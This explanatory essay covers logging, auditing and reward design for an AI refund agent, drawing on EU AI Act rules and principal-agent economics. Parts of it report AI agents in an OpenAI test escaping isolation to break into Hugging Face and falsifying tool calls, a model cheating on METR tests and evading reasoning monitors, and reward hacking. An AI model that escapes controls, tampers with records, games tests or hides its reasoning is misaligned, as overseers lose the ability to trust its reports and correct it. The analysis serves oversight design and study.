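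Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after it goes on sale, and supervise its operation. Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatic logs under their control, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Because these duties cover only logs under each party's control, a deployer that leaves the logs with its provider should settle in the contract how it will get them back.

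These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. The National Law Review reports that the regulation took effect on 27 July. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products such as medical devices. The retailer's use of an AI agent to handle refunds does not appear to be on the list of high-risk uses, but using the same agent to assess customers' creditworthiness would be.

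Keeping more records for longer conflicts with privacy. The lamp entry leads to a customer's name, her address, her complaint and a photograph of a stranger's front door. The EU's general data protection law requires companies to keep only the personal data they need, and only for as long as they need it. A hash chain seems to make compliance harder, because deleting part of an entry breaks the chain.

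The usual solution is to store the personal material separately and put only its fingerprint in the log. The retailer can then delete the customer's message without breaking the chain. It should add a random number to the message before calculating the fingerprint, and delete that number along with the message. Otherwise someone could recover a short item, such as a phone number, by trying every possibility until one matched the fingerprint.

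Access to the log also needs limits, because a more complete log would do more damage if it leaked. An employee who handles disputes has to see the whole case, but the provider can usually diagnose a fault without the customer's name. The auditor can check the chain from the fingerprints alone and ask for a sample of full entries.

### What the records revealed about the Hugging Face attack

An incident in July 2026 severely tested such records. OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well two of its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of AI agents, which it meant to keep apart from one another and off the internet. Some got past both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

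OpenAI then gave two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research six days on its premises to examine the records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They worked from a copy of the board, which had 1.2 million entries, and from about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning.

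Reading the agents' reasoning changed the investigators' explanation of the attack. The actions alone look like an attempt to steal the answers to the test. But in their reasoning, many agents had concluded that their tasks were impossible and assumed that an automated grader would read their transcripts for signs of cheating. They searched Hugging Face mainly for information about that grader. As the investigators understood it, OpenAI was not using a grader that read transcripts, and a log of actions would not have revealed the agents' mistake. The two motives are hard to separate, though. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, an AI classifier found that 97 were interested in the grader and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. OpenAI's technical report that August describes the attack as a search for solutions.

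Wijk and colleagues also checked whether the records were complete. They took 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. However, most transcripts had small gaps, and none had a time for each action, so the investigators had to reconstruct the times.

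A more serious problem was that over 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had deliberately falsified. The investigators found only small, obvious tests, but could not rule out subtler cases. A hash chain would not have helped, because the information was already false when the system recorded it. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two reports may be describing different logs, but the falsified calls are still a good reason to take entries from systems that the AI agent cannot reach.

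OpenAI relied on another organisation's records to understand the incident. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials while dealing with a break-in it had disclosed four days earlier. OpenAI's server name and the same outside account also appeared in Hugging Face's investigation.

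By then OpenAI had held some of the evidence for weeks. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to ExploitGym agents that were using a software package server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. After a second alert on 5 July, staff took the server offline, but testing resumed two days later. The alert that led to the discovery came on 19 July, six days after the main intrusion. Monitoring includes acting on the findings, which OpenAI failed to do in June.

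The dates also matter for deciding how long to keep logs. OpenAI's earliest trace of agents writing files to the server was from 20 April, three months before it connected its agents with the break-in. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have lost that trace by then.

Wijk and colleagues had far more material than they could read, with many transcripts running to millions of tokens, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do most of the reading. This used about $400,000 of computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. The AI analysts produced over a thousand pages, made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. They still thought the work would have been impossible in the time available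 without it. A refund decision is much easier to read, but the retailer also has more entries than its staff can read, and has to decide how many to check.

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period up to 13 July and excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards. The investigation also did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published account, although the investigators reported that no redaction was important to their conclusions except where they noted it. Outsiders can learn only what the holder of a record lets them see, so a deployer should agree on access before anything goes wrong.

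### Written reasoning as a record

The agents' chain of thought, the text they wrote while working towards an answer, was the most revealing part of the Hugging Face records. OpenAI now intends to have automatic monitors read this text wherever its models use tools. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, which is plausible because the agents wrote quite openly about what they were doing.

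Later models may reveal less in their written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers instructed it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. The accompanying system card calls the change in monitorability a "substantial decrease", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

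Some invented figures can illustrate what the retailer loses under Holmström's test. Suppose a suspicious sentence appears in the reasoning in 80% of cases of misconduct and 2% of honest cases. Finding one multiplies the odds of misconduct by 40, and finding none divides them by about five. If a newer model produces such a sentence in only 4% of cases of misconduct, and still in 2% of honest cases, finding one only doubles the odds and finding none barely changes them. A company could therefore log exactly the same field as before and learn much less from it.

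OpenAI also reports that Astra respects security restrictions better than its predecessor. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. The drop could reflect better conduct, but some of it could also come from misconduct that is harder to detect. Monitors that examine actions as well as reasoning reduce this ambiguity but don't remove it. OpenAI says that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that it has found no sign of encoded reasoning hidden in ordinary text. It still concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

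Researchers had expected some of this. In a 2025 paper cited by Gizmodo, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and his co-authors called written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" means of oversight. Fortune (2026) reports that some experts are now also worried about Astra's design, which uses looped Transformers. These pass their internal calculations through the same layers repeatedly before producing text. The experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until people can no longer read any of the steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning.

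A company can therefore have a complete record and still not know why its AI agent made a decision. Suppose the retailer finds that the AI agent paid one customer and refused another, although both had the same kind of claim, the same courier evidence and the same policy. Nothing in the written reasoning for either case looks unusual. The retailer could rerun the refused case many times as it was, then many times with only one input changed, such as the postcode. If changing the postcode cut refusals from 60% to 10%, the postcode would evidently be affecting decisions, even if the written reasoning never mentioned it.

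This test doesn't require anyone to interpret the model's text, but it shows only which input mattered, not why the model responded to it. It requires the exact instructions, inputs and tool results from the log, and the same version of the model. If the provider has withdrawn that version, the retailer cannot run the test, so its contract with the provider should keep old versions available for as long as customers can dispute the decisions those versions made.

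## Deciding how much to check

Having an employee check a refund decision costs $4 and can correct an error if the check happens before the refund is paid. Checking can also help measure how often the AI agent makes mistakes, or deter misconduct by someone who fears being caught. The purpose determines how many decisions to check and which ones.

### Correcting errors

As a correction, a check pays for itself if

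chance of an error × cost of an error > cost of the check.

A decision picked at random is wrong 2% of the time, so checking it prevents an expected loss of 0.02 × $60 = $1.20. Each check costs $4, so the retailer loses $2.80 on average per random check. Random checks would break even only at an error rate of 4 / 60, or about 6.7%.

The retailer can do better by choosing which decisions to check. Suppose a filter, which could be a few rules or another model, flags 500 of the month's 10,000 decisions, and those 500 include half of the 200 errors. One flagged decision in five is wrong, so each check prevents an expected loss of $12. The 500 checks cost $2,000 and prevent an expected $6,000 in losses. The other 9,500 decisions are now even less worth checking, since only about 1% of them are wrong and each check prevents an expected loss of about 63 cents.

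Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979) works out a similar rule for audits. In one version of the model, a firm has borrowed money, and only the firm knows how much it earned unless someone pays for an audit. Without an audit, the repayment cannot depend on earnings, because the firm would always report whatever let it pay least. If audits have to follow a fixed rule, the best contract sets a fixed repayment and requires an audit only when the firm says it earned too little to pay. The same reasoning explains why insurers investigate claims but not customers who make none. More cases are worth auditing when audits are cheaper.

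The nearest equivalent to Townsend's firm would be an AI agent that flags the cases it is unsure about and passes them to an employee. But the firm has money at stake, and the audit removes any gain from falsely reporting low earnings. An AI agent has no such stake in flagging uncertain cases, so the retailer has to test whether the cases it flags are the ones it tends to get wrong. Townsend also assumed that an audit always reveals the truth, which is unlikely to hold for a quick look at a refund.

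*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested how much a partial check catches. AI reviewers, all running Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked AI-written briefs containing figures from company accounts. A lookup took 3 minutes and an error that got through wasted 10 hours, so a full check of 27 minutes saved time on average if the error rate was above 27 / 600, or 4.5%. The reviewers caught 32% of the planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three, and all of them with nine. The first lookup was the most valuable because reviewers picked the faulty line about twice as often as they would have by chance. Each later lookup added only 8 or 9 percentage points. These figures are rough, since there were only 25 faulty drafts for each number of lookups, but they suggest that a short check in the right place can be worthwhile.

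### Measuring the error rate

These calculations require an error rate, which the retailer cannot estimate from the flagged cases alone. An employee who reads only those will find 20% of them wrong but learn nothing about the errors the filter missed. To measure the rate, the retailer needs some random checks, even though they cost more on average than they save by correcting errors.

A random sample of 200 decisions costs $800 and would typically contain four errors, which is consistent with a true rate between about 0.5% and 5%. A sample of 1,000 costs $4,000 and narrows the range to roughly 1.2% to 3.1%. The smaller sample may be enough, because the retailer mainly needs to know whether the rate has passed 6.7%, above which checking every decision saves money. If a model update pushed the rate to 10%, the sample of 200 would contain about 20 errors, and the retailer would learn that its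 monthly loss had risen from $12,000 to about $60,000.

If employees already check every flagged case, the random sample can come from the other 9,500. Suppose they check 200 of those and find two errors. Each checked decision stands for 47.5 decisions, so the estimated total is

100 + 2 × 47.5 = 195 errors.

Because so few of the unflagged cases are checked, one more or one fewer error in the sample would change the estimated error rate by almost half a percentage point.

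| Monthly plan | Cost of checks | Remaining loss | Agency cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | $0 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| 500 random checks | $2,000 | $11,400 | $13,400 |
| 500 flagged cases | $2,000 | $6,000 | $8,000 |
| 500 flagged cases and 200 random others | $2,800 | about $5,870 | about $8,670 |
| Every decision | $40,000 | $0 | $40,000 |

On these figures, measurement adds about $670 a month to the cheapest plan. The retailer could reduce that by sampling less often while the product stays the same and increasing the rate only after an update.

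Grouping a model's answers by its confidence before sampling them can make an estimate of its accuracy slightly more precise. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) did this with GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions, and estimated the model's accuracy from 200 answers that people had marked. Sampling each group in proportion to its size gave a typical error of 2.5 percentage points, whereas a plain random sample of 200 would give about 2.8. Taking equal numbers from each group gave 4.6, because it used too many checks on small groups.

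Auditing too little can also create work. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) models a fraud team that lets software decide only where recent audits provide enough evidence that the risk is low. On one set of transactions, with audit results arriving late, people had to review 27.0% of all cases when they audited 5% of the automated decisions, but only 23.2% when they audited 10%, because the extra audits produced enough evidence to automate more. Above 10%, the audits added more work than they saved, and at 30% people reviewed 37.6% of cases. On two other datasets, where results arrived immediately, the best audit rate was 20%, so a company would have to find the best rate for its own cases.

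### Deterring misconduct

The economics of deterrence starts from an article that Gary Becker published in 1968. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of it, assumes that people commit an offence if they expect more from it than from another use of their time. Let Y be the gain from the offence, p the probability of conviction and f the punishment, expressed in money. The offender's expected utility is

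p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y).

For someone who neither likes nor dislikes risk, this comes down to Y − pf. If the alternative is worth nothing, the threat deters when

p × f > Y.

Suppose the retailer hires an outside firm to review the 500 flagged cases. The firm earns $4 per case and can save $3 by approving one unread. The retailer rechecks 5% of the approvals. An unread approval looks suspicious only if the decision was wrong, as it is in one flagged case in five, so the chance of discovery is 0.05 × 0.20 = 1%. To deter unread approvals, the penalty for each wrong approval discovered would have to exceed $300.

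Catching more offenders costs money, whereas a bigger fine costs almost nothing to impose. So if offenders respond only to the chance of being caught multiplied by the fine, the cheapest policy is to catch very few and fine them heavily. Becker noted, however, that people with court experience generally thought the chance of conviction mattered more than the punishment. In his model, that means offenders like risk. Heavy fines also fail against people who cannot pay them. Townsend found that lenders can similarly save money by auditing at random, checking only some of the firms that report low earnings, provided that a firm caught lying loses enough.

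Random checks can deter only someone who responds to incentives. They may deter the provider if its fee depends on the results. But the retailer has little reason to expect them to deter the AI agent, because incentives offered in a prompt had no detectable effect in the experiments by Su and by Belotti and colleagues.

AI agents can still react to the prospect of a check, but they don't necessarily behave better. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the grader they expected. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test. This is a reason to distrust a good test result, but it doesn't establish that the models weigh penalties.

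### An auditor who stops looking

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, applied Becker's reasoning to the training of AI systems. Their model has two players. A solver answers questions, and an auditor decides whether to pay for an investigation of the answer. The solver gets some benefit, Ω, from a persuasive wrong answer. It receives a reward of r_A unless an investigation finds the answer wrong, in which case it receives the lower amount r_M. Good behaviour pays if

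probability of an audit × (r_A − r_M) > Ω,

which is Becker's condition again. The difference is that the auditor also has to find the work worthwhile. It earns a reward for each error it catches, pays for every audit, and pays extra for accusing a solver that was right. If the solver almost never misbehaves, auditing loses money and the auditor stops. The solver can then misbehave safely, which makes auditing profitable again.

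The two forces balance at

share of good answers = (catch reward − audit cost) / (catch reward + false-alarm cost)

probability of an audit = Ω / (r_A − r_M).

With a catch reward of 10, an audit cost of 1 and a false-alarm cost of 2, the solver behaves well 75% of the time. If Ω is 1 and the gap between r_A and r_M is 5, the auditor checks 20% of answers. Doubling the gap to 10 cuts the checks to 10%, but the solver still behaves well 75% of the time. Economists call this result the paradox of penalties. Agarwal and colleagues cite laboratory experiments with people in which heavier punishment reduced inspection, as the theory predicts, but also deterred offenders more than predicted.

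The balance is also unstable, so they proposed changing the rewards during training. They tested this with two copies of a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The solver wrote a program or declined to answer, and the auditor either wrote a test meant to expose a bug or let the program pass. After each of 80 rounds, a controller chose among eight reward schemes according to which had been working best. The share of samples in which the solver submitted wrong code fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. It stayed between 59.8% and 62.2% in three comparison runs, two with fixed rewards for both models and one that trained only the solver.

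Some of the improvement came from the solver declining more often. It chose which problems to decline fairly well. When forced to attempt them, it got 86% wrong, compared with 58% across all problems. On a separate set of programming problems, it submitted wrong code less often than a solver trained with a simple fixed reward, but solved fewer problems. A refund agent trained this way would presumably pass more cases to employees, at $4 each. The result also comes from only one training run per method.

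Agarwal and colleagues call a reward an incentive if training on it makes a behaviour more likely, and they don't claim that the model thinks about penalties. By this definition, checking 5% of refunds deters the retailer's AI agent only if someone retrains the agent on the results.

Even during training, the experiment doesn't isolate deterrence. The researchers tested whether the solver's code was correct, and the results affected its reward whether or not the auditor caught anything. Under the default scheme, correct code earned 1.0 and an uncaught error 0.1. Two of the other schemes penalised uncaught errors outright. The solver therefore had a reason to write correct code even without an auditor. A cleaner experiment would let errors affect the reward only when an audit found them, then vary the audit rate and the penalty separately to see whether behaviour depends on the product of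 the two.

In one run with the default rewards fixed, the auditor stopped looking for errors and was letting 99.7% of programs pass by the middle of training. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the solver becoming more competent, as their model predicts. But at the end of training, the solver's code was still wrong in about 60% of held-out samples, so the auditor still had many errors to find. The rewards may have discouraged it from checking, since the penalty for a badly formed test was 2.0 and the reward for a successful catch was only 1.0.

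Agarwal and colleagues suggest a remedy that also suits the refund desk, although they did not test it. An external judge reviews every answer the auditor flags, plus a random share of the rest, and the auditor is penalized for any error found among the answers it passed. The retailer's 200 random checks do much the same for its filter. Without them, the filter could stop flagging errors and the retailer might mistake the drop in flags for an improvement. They also cite a 2026 paper by Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, in which random audits could outperform checks of the least confident answers when the confidence scores were unreliable.

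### Checkers with the same blind spots

A company worried about missed errors may add a second check. If two checks each catch 80% of errors and miss different ones by chance, together they miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If they have the same blind spots, they still miss 20%, and the second check has added nothing. In between, with r for the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

0.04 + 0.16 × r.

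AI reviewers appear to be well short of independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI models judged the same 1,000 items. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the panel carried about as much information as

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when independent errors would have produced less than one such case. A correlation of that size between the two checks above would leave about 10% of errors undetected, rather than 4%.

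Buying the reviewer from a different company may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers on one test of preferences between answers, compared with 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. Adding five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, to six leading ones raised the number of effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But the open-weight models were less accurate on that test, so a company should check that the mixed panel makes fewer mistakes.

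A second AI reviewer of a different type may also miss the first one's errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built specifically to make judgements. The language models repeated nearly all of one such model's confident errors, and passing cases from one type to the other helped little. The judges agreed with one another more than with the human ratings. This gives some reason to think a person would catch errors that a second AI reviewer misses, though part of the gap may come from disagreement among the human raters.

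The retailer's situation is slightly different, because its reviewer checks another system's work instead of voting alongside it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model judging less accurate models overstated their accuracy, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. The effect was especially strong for models from the same provider. A retailer that uses the provider's own model to review refunds could therefore get an error rate that is too low, because the reviewer misreads the same receipts as the system it checks.

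Even an independent second check can cost more than it saves. Suppose employees catch 80 of the 100 errors among the flagged cases. Another employee would have to read the remaining 420 decisions, at a cost of $1,680, to catch 16 more errors worth $960 in total. A second check would be worthwhile only if it cost much less per decision, or if another filter could pick out the doubtful cases.

### How well people review at volume

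If a $4 check takes an employee eight minutes, checking the 500 flagged cases takes about 67 hours a month. Checking all 10,000 would take 1,333 hours, or the work of about eight people. If a manager required this without hiring anyone, employees would sign off on every decision after reading very little of it.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that the quality of review declines whenever the volume of material stays above what reviewers can handle, and that the reviewers may still take the blame for what gets through. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the decline in stages. Reviewers begin to trust the software too much, repeated requests for approval tire them, and in time they may lose the skills they need to judge the work. Both works base their arguments on earlier research on automation, and neither measures how many cases a person can review before quality falls.

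The evidence on overtrust (automation bias) is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker among specialists doing something close to their real work, and all four studies that found no bias were of this kind. This suggests that a refund specialist would review better than a hired stranger, but it doesn't establish that the specialist would stay alert through hundreds of similar cases.

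Checking flagged cases can be worthwhile even if the reviewer misses some mistakes. Each check costs $4 and is worth $12 if the reviewer always spots a mistake, so it is worth more than it costs if the reviewer spots more than one in three. Random checks would lose money even if the reviewer spotted every mistake.

The retailer can find out how many mistakes its reviewers spot by planting some. Agarwal and colleagues cite the economist David Rahman, who showed that a principal can keep a monitor honest by occasionally arranging violations for it to find. Suppose 5% of the cases sent to the outside review firm are refund decisions the retailer knows are wrong. Approving a case unread now carries a 5% chance of discovery instead of 1%, so the penalty has to exceed only $60, rather than $300, to outweigh the $3 saved. Careful readers will miss some planted errors too. If they miss one in five,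 reading a case lowers the chance of a penalty only from 5% to 1%, and the penalty has to exceed $75.

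## Training the model on the principal's objectives

An employee who corrects a wrong refund decision fixes one case, but the correction can affect every later case if the retailer passes it to the company that trains the model. This is because training adjusts the parameters that produce the model's answers. The developer normally does the training, though a provider can often train a model further for its own product.

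### How a reward changes a model

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. This gives it a lot of knowledge but no strong tendency to do as people ask. The developer then usually trains it to imitate examples of good answers. Rewards come after that, and one common source of them is human preference:

1. The model writes two replies to the same request, such as a complaint about a missing lamp.
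2. A person picks the better reply.
3. After thousands of such choices, the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict them. It gives each reply a score r, and the predicted chance that people prefer reply A to reply B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). A lead of one point means a 73% chance.
4. The language model writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. The developer usually subtracts a penalty for moving far from the original model, because the reward model is reliable only for replies similar to those people compared.

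Some methods skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly from the comparisons.

Reinforcement learning on scored tasks replaces the human preference with a check, such as whether a computer program passes its tests. Suppose the model attempts an old refund claim eight times, and employees have already established the right decision. Six attempts are right and score 1, and two are wrong and score 0, so the average is 0.75. The algorithm makes each right attempt more likely, with a weight of 0.25, and each wrong attempt less likely, with a weight of 0.75. It repeats this over thousands of claims. The score applies to the whole attempt, so a right decision reached without opening the courier's photo gets as much reinforcement as a careful one.

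### How training differs from a contract

Employers also base rewards on measures of performance. Kaltenpoth and Müller give an example in which project managers would rather deliver poor software than miss a deadline, so their employer pays them a bonus for user satisfaction. A developer that trains a model on customers' ratings uses much the same measure.

A bonus works on a manager because the manager wants money, whereas training changes what an AI system tends to do, whether or not it wants anything. A reward in training can therefore work where a promise of money in a prompt has little effect.

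A manager can also turn the job down, so the contract has to offer at least as much as the alternatives, plus something extra if the pay depends on luck. A model can't refuse the terms, so the developer pays no wage and no compensation for risk. The developer can also average out a noisy score by collecting more attempts. But it loses a useful warning, since employees who think a target is foolish may say so or leave. A model may still limit what training changes by pretending to go along. Researchers worried about this when they offered Claude compensation for disclosing its objections instead.

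The effect of training also outlasts the reward. A manager may stop caring about user satisfaction when the bonus ends, but a trained model keeps its habits when it handles refunds for a retailer, even if nobody is scoring it. The retailer can therefore keep the benefit without measuring every decision, but it can't remove a bad habit by cancelling the reward. Someone has to retrain the model, replace it, or restrict it with instructions and permissions.

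### When only one task is measured

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmström and Milgrom (1991) tried to explain why many jobs pay a fixed wage even when the employer can measure some of the work. They discuss a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents expected teachers to spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on curiosity, creative thinking and communication.

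In their model, an agent divides effort between two tasks, and the principal can measure only one. If the agent is indifferent to risk, the best bonus for an extra hour on the measured task is

B₁ − B₂ × d,

where B₁ is what that hour is worth to the principal, B₂ is what an hour on the unmeasured task is worth, and d is the number of unmeasured hours that each extra measured hour displaces. Suppose B₁ is $30 and B₂ is $50. If the tasks don't compete, the best bonus is $30. If each measured hour displaces 0.4 hours of the other task, it falls to $10, and at 0.6 hours it is zero. An agent who dislikes risk should get a weaker bonus still. But if the tasks help each other, d is negative and the bonus should be higher.

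Holmström and Milgrom also describe a homeowner who can measure whether a builder finishes on time, but not his courtesy or attention to detail. They assume that the job is worthless without some of the unmeasured work, and that the builder will put in a reasonable amount of effort for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how he divides it between tasks. Any bonus for punctuality would then lead him to put all his effort into finishing on time, so the best contract has no bonus.

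Now suppose the provider trains the refund desk's model on customer satisfaction, which it can measure with a one-question survey. It leaves out correctness, which costs $4 a decision to check. An AI agent that approves every claim satisfies 95% of customers. One that decides every claim correctly has to ask more questions, which annoys some of the people it pays, and it has to refuse the 15% of claims that are invalid. If it satisfies 92% of the customers it pays and 12% of those it refuses, its score is

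0.85 × 92% + 0.15 × 12% = 80%.

Training therefore favours approving everything, which costs the retailer

10,000 × 0.15 × $60 = $90,000 a month.

The retailer was losing $12,000 a month to errors before. If it looked only at the survey, it would think the product had improved.

Approving an invalid claim is an unintended way to raise the score, which AI researchers call reward hacking. It differs somewhat from the teachers' problem, which arises because teachers have limited time, whereas approving an invalid claim doesn't take effort away from anything else. People also do this. Holmström and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 giving her classes answers to a state test to improve her own rating.

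The provider could add correctness to the reward. Suppose a satisfied customer earns the model one point, employees check a share q of its decisions during training, and each error they find costs k points. Approving everything now earns an average of 0.95 − 0.15 × q × k points, while correct decisions still earn 0.80. Correct decisions therefore score higher if

q × k > 1.

If employees check 5% of decisions and spot every error, the penalty has to exceed 20 points. This resembles Becker's rule for fines, except that the penalty works without the model fearing it or having money to pay it. A large penalty that rarely applies makes training less stable, and no penalty helps with errors that employees can't recognise.

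Another option is to leave satisfaction out of the reward. A fixed wage works for the builder because he is willing to do some good work anyway, and a model may already have learned to be polite in earlier training. The provider could also split the job. Holmström and Milgrom found that employers should put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure ones in another. One model could write the messages and learn from customer ratings, and another could decide the claims and learn from checked decisions. This works only if the first model can't change the decision or promise a refund to please the customer.

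Holmström and Milgrom treat restrictions as a substitute for rewards when performance is hard to measure. In their view, a salesperson on commission should be allowed to do more personal business during working hours than a bureaucrat on a fixed wage. By this reasoning, the retailer should set tighter permissions at the refund desk for the decisions it finds hardest to judge.

Satisfaction is also an awkward objective because the retailer wants satisfied customers largely so that they come back. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people ultimately want with their beliefs about how to get it. A model trained on the survey learns to satisfy customers even when that no longer helps the retailer, for example by paying someone who makes a false claim every month.

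### What fills the gaps

The retailer could keep adding terms to the reward, for fraud, speed, tone and repeat custom. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that such a list is never complete. The ideal contract would state what the agent receives for every action in every situation, and economists have long accepted that people can rarely write one. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. Rewards have similar gaps. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it circled the targets that earned points without ever finishing the race.

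Most of the reasons for gaps in contracts have a counterpart in training. The refund examples here are invented.

| Reason for a gap in a contract | Counterpart in a reward | Example at the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody thinks of every situation | The same | Two people claim a refund for one gift |
| Drafting takes effort | Designing a reward takes effort | The provider writes no score for rare products |
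| A court can't verify a fact | No known method can teach the system to act on it | Whether the customer is telling the truth |
| The parties expect to renegotiate | The developer expects to revise the reward | The provider waits for the first month's complaints |
| A third party will settle disputes | A third party will settle unclear cases | An employee decides contested claims |

Human contracts work despite these gaps because law and custom in effect add terms to them, and both sides can predict roughly what those terms are. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker paid for each box she carries across a room. If a vase appears in her path, she walks around it, although the contract doesn't mention vases. If she broke it, a court might make her pay for the damage, her employer might dismiss her, other employers might hear about it, and she might feel ashamed. A robot that receives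 a reward only for moving boxes has no such reason to avoid the vase.

A rule against breaking things wouldn't solve the problem, because the boxes might contain medical equipment that injured people urgently need, or the vase might be sacred to those same people. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems that can predict which actions a community would condemn in a particular situation, and that count this condemnation against an action when deciding what to do. They don't propose training the systems in one community's values.

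Prediction looks much easier now than in 2018, because language models have learned from a vast amount of writing about what people consider wrong. If asked directly, the refund desk's model would probably answer that the retailer doesn't want to pay a claim the customer has admitted is false. Its training determines whether it gives this enough weight when it could score higher by ignoring it.

### A model that cheats on its tests

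Some recent models break even the stated terms of a task. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and counted it as cheating when the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy the task disallowed. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

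METR usually counts those attempts as failures, and doing so gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, but the interval widened to 13 to 11,400 hours because no data remained for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement.

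METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR thinks the prompts and the wording of the tasks can also affect the rate, and its test wasn't designed to identify which part of the model's training was responsible. Still, if a developer trains a model on similar tasks and scores them automatically, any cheating its checks miss is recorded as a success, and training makes the cheating more likely.

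METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so easy to see. It credits OpenAI for not training the model against its written reasoning, since such training could teach the model to hide its intentions. A penalty for suspicious sentences would have the same weakness as a reward for satisfaction, because the model could avoid the penalty by cheating less or by writing less about cheating. METR could therefore become more worried if later models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might only be hiding it better. GPT-6 Astra's lower count of flags already raises that doubt.

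### Do models come to want the reward?

Such cheating may occur because training has made the model pursue reward for its own sake, though AI researchers disagree about how likely this is. Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. Turner argued that common kinds of reinforcement learning wouldn't usually produce one. The reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to strengthen whatever led to a good score. The model doesn't receive it as an employee receives a bonus, and needn't pursue it. On this view, a model that approves every refund has learned to approve refunds rather than to pursue reward.

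Turner originally argued, in part, that a system would have learned nothing about rewards early in training and so couldn't start by seeking them. This doesn't apply to language models, which learn about rewards from text before reinforcement learning begins, and Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did. He still distinguishes finding an unintended solution, which models often do, from trying to increase the reward signal itself.

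Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested a weaker form of the idea. They call a model reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards, whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. In one example, a user asked an OpenAI model in training for a random odd number, but stray text described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

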